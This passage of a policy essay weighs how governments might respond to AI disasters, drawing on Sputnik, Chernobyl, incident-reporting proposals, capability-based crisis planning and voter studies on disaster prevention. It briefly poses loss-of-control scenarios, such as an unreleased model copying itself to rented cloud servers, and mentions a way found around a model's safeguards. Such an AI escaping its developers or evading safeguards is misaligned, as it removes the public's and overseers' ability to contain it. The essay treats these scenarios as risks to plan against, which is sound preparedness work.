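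Much of this also predated Sputnik. Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007) says that school reform had been "on the table for most of a decade". The education act paid for school laboratories and low-interest student loans. Its drafters had to settle for loans because some lawmakers considered scholarships too socialist, according to WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. Sputnik had little to do with how American students should pay for college, but it gave people who wanted federal money for education a reason that Congress would accept.

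Eisenhower had never thought of the satellite programme as a race and considered many of the demands an overreaction. He scaled some of them back but still agreed to more defence spending than he thought necessary. John F. Kennedy then campaigned in 1960 on closing a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. As president, he decided to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union had at the time.

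Spending on science and rockets was a well-aimed response to Sputnik if the danger was that the United States would fall behind, and some of that spending brought benefits for decades. But if the danger was nuclear war, a larger arsenal was at best a partial answer, even if it helped to deter an attack. People could have taken Sputnik as a reason to negotiate limits on missiles, but they mostly took it as a reason to build more of them.

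### When an AI attack leads to more AI

AI disasters could have the same effect. Suppose AI agents working for a foreign government shut down an American city's electricity for three days. One senator might conclude that nobody should build such agents until their makers can control them, and another that America needs better agents than its enemy has. The second senator has an easier case to make, because companies are ready to sell the product and the money would create jobs. This is why the eight conditions researchers have proposed for a warning shot include turning people against further AI development.

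Spending on defence can still be sensible. An AI system that finds weaknesses in a hospital's software before attackers do makes patients safer. But the spending becomes a problem when it funds ever more capable models, or gives agents that nobody fully understands access to the systems they are supposed to protect. A government could avoid some of this by spending the money on repairs, manual backup controls and existing models. It would also help to ask whether each purchase would still make anyone safer if the next attack came from the supplier's own model.

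Fear of a rival could speed up AI development more than any attack would. If a Chinese company released a model clearly better than any American one, Congress could react as it did to Sputnik, even if nobody had been hurt. President Trump already talks about AI as a race that America has to win. Each side's extra spending would then frighten the other. The Soviet Union and the United States could leave their missiles in silos, but a company that has trained a more capable AI system will usually want to use it straight away, including to build the next one.

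Alarm led to a race after Sputnik, but it led to cooperation within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which also happened during the Cold War. The Soviet Union's rivals had a great deal to gain from better rockets but nothing to gain from a worse reactor accident of their own. An AI disaster might therefore lead to cooperation if it looked like a failure of control, and to a race if it showed off a rival's abilities. Many disasters would do both, so the first explanation the public hears could matter a lot.

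### When crude restraint buys time

A measure meant to solve another problem may still be worth having if it slows AI down. If a parliament bans new data centres because voters are angry about their electricity bills, developers end up with less computing power, even if the parliament never considered the risk of losing control of AI. The local limits on data centres that American voters approved in November 2026 could help a little, as long as developers cannot build in the next county instead.

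How much a crude measure helps depends on how developers and ministers respond to it. In the earlier example with a doubling time of four months, a six-month freeze let the unprepared government finish with two months to spare. But suppose developers keep improving their software during the freeze and make up half of the lost progress soon after it ends. The freeze then adds only three months, and the government is a month late. The government is also a month late if developers make up none of the lost progress but ministers think they have dealt with AI and start work on the permanent law three months later than they would have without the freeze.

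Foreign competition also limits what a freeze on AI development can achieve. If a country freezes development when it is eight months ahead of a foreign competitor, and the competitor continues at the same pace, the freeze holds back the world's most advanced AI for the first eight months. After that the competitor takes the lead, and a longer freeze mainly changes who builds the dangerous system. A short freeze by the leading country can therefore make sense even without a treaty, but a long one requires the competitor to stop too.

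Crude restrictions also have to apply to the right developers. Limits on chip sales to China, for example, provide no extra time if a company in California builds the first uncontrollable system. A ban on public chatbots could make matters worse if it left companies with more computing power for internal research and gave outsiders fewer chances to notice faults. A hasty law may also be hard to remove, as Barnett feared, so a restriction that provides six extra months could burden harmless uses of AI for twenty years.

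An expiry date is the usual protection against bad emergency laws. Congress set several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 and, after a short extension, renewed the Act in March 2006. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* says the administration gave almost none of the details needed to judge what the powers had achieved, so the review was less useful. An expiry date carries a further risk for a freeze on AI. The freeze would end unless its supporters won the argument again, without a recent disaster to point to and perhaps after the public had lost interest.

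## What preparation before a crisis is worth

A government that writes its AI law in the weeks after a disaster has little time to work out which developers the law should cover or when it should expire. It could do much of this work beforehand. Preparatory policy work means drafting laws, building institutions, monitoring AI and running exercises before a crisis, so that a later reaction is faster or better targeted. Its value depends on how well governments would respond to a crisis without it.

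### When preparation changes the outcome

Preparation matters mainly when governments could succeed or fail depending on how quickly they act and what they target. It adds little if they would react well enough without it, and nothing if every reaction would come too late however well they had prepared.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these three possibilities are 30, 30 and 40 per cent. If unprepared governments succeed 40 per cent of the time when the outcome is open, and prepared ones 65 per cent, preparation adds 25 percentage points in that case. Since that case has a 40 per cent chance of arising, preparation raises the overall chance of success by 10 percentage points. The table compares this view with an optimist's and a pessimist's.

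| | Good reaction anyway | Too late anyway | Outcome open | Success if unprepared | Success if prepared | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle view | 30% | 30% | 40% | 46% | 56% | 10 points |
| Optimist | 80% | 10% | 10% | 84% | 86.5% | 2.5 points |
| Pessimist | 5% | 85% | 10% | 9% | 11.5% | 2.5 points |

The optimist and the pessimist both think preparation adds only 2.5 points, because the optimist expects governments to manage without it and the pessimist expects them to fail even with it.

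Someone who expects a strong reaction isn't necessarily an optimist in this sense. Barnett, for example, would probably call the outcome open, because he expects rules but worries that they will be poorly targeted.

Being unsure whether the optimist or the pessimist is right does not make preparation more valuable either. Someone who gives them equal credence still puts only a 10 per cent chance on an open outcome. To value preparation highly, that person needs a reason to expect a close race between governments and AI. Several of METR's doubling times fall in the range where preparation changed the outcome in the earlier timing example, but this is a weak reason because the length of the window in that example was a guess.

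This simple model leaves out how bad failure would be and how much success would cost. A gain of 2.5 points is worth a great deal if failure means extinction. It removes about a sixth of the risk that the optimist thinks remains, and it raises the pessimist's chance of success by more than a quarter. Preparation can also make success cheaper, for instance if early inspections mean that a government never has to close data centres.

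Preparation can also do harm, and optimists have the most reason to fear premature rules. Suppose a clumsy early law lowers the chance of success by four percentage points in the situations where governments would otherwise have reacted well. Optimists then lose 3.2 points, more than the 2.5 they gain from preparation. Someone with the middle view loses 1.2 points and still comes out well ahead.

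Finally, some preparation can delay the point of no return. If better security stopped thieves from copying a dangerous model, an otherwise hopeless situation might still be open. Moving five points of probability from "too late" to "open" would add 3.25 points for a prepared government, more than doubling the pessimist's gain.

### What each kind of work speeds up

Different kinds of preparation shorten different stages of a government's reaction time.

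| Work | Stage it mainly shortens | How |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Recognition | Officials hear of a failure within days |
| Monitoring | Recognition | Officials know what unreleased models can do |
| Draft laws and emergency powers | Agreement and enactment | Legislators start from a text that experts have already criticised, or officials can act at once |
| Commitments triggered by set capabilities | Agreement | Politicians settle the response in advance |
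| Exercises | Implementation | Agencies discover which staff and powers they lack |
| Verification | Agreement between states | Each state can check that the other complies |

An existing emergency power saves more time than a draft law, because a minister can use it the same day, while legislators still have to vote on a draft. The vote also makes a draft harder to abuse.

If-then commitments are agreements to act once AI reaches a specified capability, similar to the trigger suggested earlier for a speed-up in AI research. Politicians may find these commitments easier to accept before they know which company will be hurt, though they can still disagree later about whether AI has reached the specified capability.

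Governments don't always fix the problems that exercises reveal. In 2016 Britain rehearsed its response to a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, and officials concluded that the country could not cope with a severe one. They had not fixed many of the problems when Covid-19 arrived.

Verification may take longest, because engineers have to invent some of the methods. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. A treaty limiting AI might also cover only what inspectors can check, so research on checking how a data centre uses its chips could let governments agree on more. Governments could also set up a body of inspectors early, since having the IAEA already in place probably saved years after Chernobyl.

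### A proposal for reporting incidents

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes how compulsory reporting might work in the United States. Before releasing a powerful model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a programmer with no security training find and exploit weaknesses in real software.

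Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if nobody came to harm. Ortega prefers this to a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which depends on whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. If a model helps somebody attack a water treatment plant, the developer's staff may not know enough about water systems to judge whether serious harm is plausible. They can more easily check whether they had claimed the model couldn't help with such an attack.

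The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response. Afterwards, the agency's investigators could demand records and access to the model, and order every relevant developer to fix the weakness they found.

Ortega illustrates this with an example in which a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The developer reports the misuse six hours after finding out, and the agency warns the grid's operator. Twenty days after the report, the agency begins to investigate the cause. It discovers a new way around the model's safeguards and requires developers to test for this weakness before they release other models.

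Each part of the proposal has a precedent in nuclear power, aviation or biological research. American nuclear plants must report incidents, including near-misses, within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. In 2024 one plant reported that a secondary containment system had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was imminent. These precedents show that fast reporting is practical, but reform can still be slow. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the American regulator did not issue new fire safety rules until 1980.

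In the Medicare breach, for example, a 24-hour rule would have cut at least four weeks from the delay between OpenAI documenting the breach and telling the Australian government. It would not have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed the breach, and Ortega doesn't specify how hard developers should have to look.

His proposal also covers only publicly released systems, so it might not have applied to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found while reviewing its own tests. He mentions that developers could write similar cases for models they use internally. He also acknowledges that developers have an incentive to claim as little as possible in their cases, so that fewer events count as incidents, and suggests letting the agency review each case before the model's release.

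### Planning for abilities instead of predictions

A prompt report does little good if the agency that receives it has no power or staff to respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to work out what a government would need to be able to do in an AI emergency.

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those that rank highest. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Experts disagree so widely about AI that ranking its risks by likelihood would be mostly guesswork.

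Planners can ask useful questions about an event without knowing how likely it is. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Somebody has to detect it, an agency has to take charge, and officials need legal authority to make the cloud company shut the machines down. If nobody can name the agency or the law, the planners have found a gap.

Mengesha and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

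1. Collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. They use four types: loss of control, concentration of power, and attacks using AI with biology or with computer hacking. Each type has three yes-or-no features, which allow eight combinations.
2. List what a government might have to do, such as cut off a model that is in public use. They list 65 such capabilities.
3. Rate each capability in each scenario. Raters judge whether the government needs it, whether the government could improvise it in time, whether the response would fail without it, how well it would work and how much damage it would do.
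4. Choose a rule for setting priorities. A government could favour what helps in most scenarios without much damage, or what might stop the very worst ones.

Scenarios for loss of control can differ in whether a few actors control the AI, whether the harm is tangible and whether AI has started to improve itself. Choosing these features before writing the scenarios makes it harder for planners to fill the list with whatever worries them most. In the 2000s, the US government based a list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

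In a first trial, the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and it considers the results illustrative. In most cases, a competent government could not have improvised what it needed. The shortfall was 62 per cent for loss-of-control scenarios and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The difference seems plausible, since governments already have health and security agencies but no equivalent for an AI system that escapes its developer.

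Mobilising government agencies and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. A government could therefore choose a lead agency for each type of crisis now, at very little cost, without first settling how likely the crisis is.

Coordination seldom decides the outcome, though. The team found that mobilising agencies could stop a crisis without severe side effects in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model. A government that does only the cheap work of improving coordination could still be unable to stop a crisis.

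Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance of all 12 working would be only 28 per cent. Preparation would then achieve little until it was nearly complete, so half the work may provide much less than half the 25-point gain in the earlier example. But the same small team decided which capabilities were indispensable, and an incomplete response might still limit the damage.

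The method also doesn't tell a government *when* to use what it has built, so planners would still need to agree on triggers.

### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, but spend almost any amount of money on building the capacity to regulate it well. It assumes that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody can predict what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. It also assumes that AI's military uses mean governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that building the capacity to do so takes years, because an agency has to recruit scarce experts and learn to handle secrets.

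They would start with information. Developers would publish some of it and report more sensitive details to a federal agency, and independent auditors would check their claims. The law would protect employees who told the agency about a serious danger, even if their company had broken no law. They also propose more government testing of models, standards to prevent model theft, and a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

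These measures would burden companies very little. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock think even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would be worth its price. The main constraint may be finding skilled staff rather than money. AI companies can pay many times a government salary, and good engineers who do join an agency have to learn how to work in one.

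The essay also opposes broad federal bans on state AI laws before any federal rules exist. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it might abolish the state rules and never replace them.

Preparation could also appeal to opponents of regulation, since a frightened government with no expertise is more likely to pass harsh and useless rules. OpenAI supports compulsory incident reports, which suggests that such measures are easy to accept, but Congress has not required them, so they may be harder to pass than the essay implies.

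A bigger problem is that the strategy depends on clear evidence arriving while a government can still use it. Even the prepared government in the timing example reacted too late when capability doubled every two months. If progress is that fast, a government has to restrict AI before it is sure the restrictions are needed.

### Why governments prepare too little

Preparing for disasters seems to win few votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) studied federal disaster spending and the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. It distinguished relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning.

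The study tested whether the president's party did better in a county after the government spent more there in the three years before an election. It controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings in each election, disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county. A second model estimated how spending affected later damage.

| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
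| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party | Up 0.77 points if spending rises from $1 to $10 per person | No clear effect |
| Effect on later damage | No clear effect | About $7.37 less per extra dollar within one election cycle |

Defences keep working after the next election, so Healy and Malhotra estimated the total benefit of a dollar of preparedness at about $15. The estimate assumes an interest rate of 4 per cent and that defences lose 6 per cent of their value each year. It is an average, so an extra dollar would achieve less if governments fund the most urgent projects first.

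Presidents therefore had an electoral reason to spend on relief, which won them one additional vote for about every $27,000, but almost none to prevent the damage. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Money that helped local governments clear debris had no clear effect. This is discouraging for AI, because hiring more inspectors doesn't put money directly in voters' hands.

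Voters may like prevention more than these election results suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). When asked to choose, 69 per cent prioritised prevention and 20 per cent prioritised relief. Most kept this preference after reading arguments for relief. Local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention were about as likely to pass as other measures.

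The two studies can both be right, since one measured what people want and the other measured what they reward. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention, whereas relief follows a disaster already in the news. They cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. A politician who prepares for an AI crisis may therefore gain more from publicising the work than they expect. Still, the people surveyed were not a random sample, and it is easier to say you support prevention than to vote for the politician who funded it.

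A disaster can make preparation popular for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the real drop was probably smaller. Even so, a government that sets up an AI agency after an incident would be sensible to secure several years of funding for it while people still remember what happened.

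Preparation for AI is also at a disadvantage because nobody can calculate its return. Floods happen every year, so economists can compare places that built defences with places that didn't. They have no such record for a loss of control over AI. If preparation prevents one, many voters may conclude that the danger was never real, as they did after Y2K.

### How preparation can go wrong

Plans made before a crisis can go out of date. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the release still shows how quickly a threshold can stop covering the right models. The AI Kill Switch Act also uses the $100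 million figure.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency set such thresholds, because it can change them faster than a legislature can. They admit that this gives unelected officials more power. American courts have become less willing to allow that. Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing plans whenever AI passes an agreed milestone. They point out that the American list built on terrorism scenarios kept shaping planning long after the threats had changed.

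Early rules can also lock in a mistake. In 1992 Congress regulated the home taping of music, and personal computers soon made most of the law irrelevant. That law did little damage, but an AI law aimed at the wrong danger could convince legislators that they had dealt with the problem. Even a draft law carries some of this risk, because legislators in a crisis tend to adopt whatever is ready. It would be safer to prepare several drafts for different dangers and let critics examine them while there is time to change them.

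Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because governments can abuse them. They describe a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War punished Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation by misusing powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. But they concede that in a real emergency a government might need to do the same things, such as force a company to change a model.

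Governments would find it hard to do without such powers entirely. In the trial by Mengesha and colleagues, the only capabilities needed in the worst scenarios but not in milder ones were ways to contain AI models and the computers they run on. A government that followed *Radical Optionality* might recognise such an emergency quickly but then have to ask its legislature for permission to stop it.

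As a compromise, legislators could write a narrow emergency law in advance but require a vote to activate it. The law might let officials suspend a particular model for 30 days, subject to court review. The vote would take a few days, but legislators would not have to draft the law under pressure.

Readiness can also become an excuse to wait, because a minister who has a plan can tell worried voters that everything is under control. The widespread belief that Britain was well prepared for a pandemic contributed to its slow response in February 2020. In the timing example with a doubling time of four months, even the prepared government would fail if confidence in its plans delayed recognition by nine months.

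Publishing the results of exercises would make false confidence harder to maintain, and so would commitments to act once a precisely defined trigger is reached. Such commitments help only if they are still in force at that point. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy now makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking verifiable measures. A law is harder to change than a company's own policy because it requires a vote.

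### Preparing or pressing for action now

People who think a late reaction will fail have good reason to press for restrictions immediately, because an early halt could succeed where every late reaction would fail. Preparation adds nothing in those cases.

On the earlier numbers, the choice between preparation and a campaign for immediate action depends heavily on one's outlook. Suppose the campaign would avert the catastrophe if it succeeded. In the middle view, unprepared governments fail 54 per cent of the time, so the campaign needs about a 19 per cent chance of success to match the 10 points that preparation adds. The optimist needs about 16 per cent. The pessimist, who expects unprepared governments to fail 91 per cent of the time, needs less than 3 per cent, and so can sensibly choose a campaign that will almost certainly fail.

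This comparison assumes that both kinds of work take the same effort and that an early halt would succeed. It also leaves out what society would lose from a halt if the danger turned out to be small. Winter and Bullock think this loss could be very large. They argue that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, that powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that authoritarian states would continue the research. The last argument is weaker against a treaty that those states join than against a halt by democracies alone.

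They also consider strict measures unrealistic, and wrote in April 2026 that a moratorium on building data centres had no chance of becoming law soon. That November, American voters approved local limits on data centres. These limits fall far short of a national moratorium, but they suggest that what is politically possible can change within months, and that people who work only on proposals that look realistic today may have nothing ready when that happens.

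The two strategies overlap more than this suggests. Compulsory reports help a government prepare and give campaigners evidence that it should act now. A campaign that fails this year can still leave behind a finished bill, which legislators may take up after the next disaster. Campaigners for a halt could make their bill much more useful by working out who would inspect the data centres, how other countries would join and what conditions would have to be met before development could resume.
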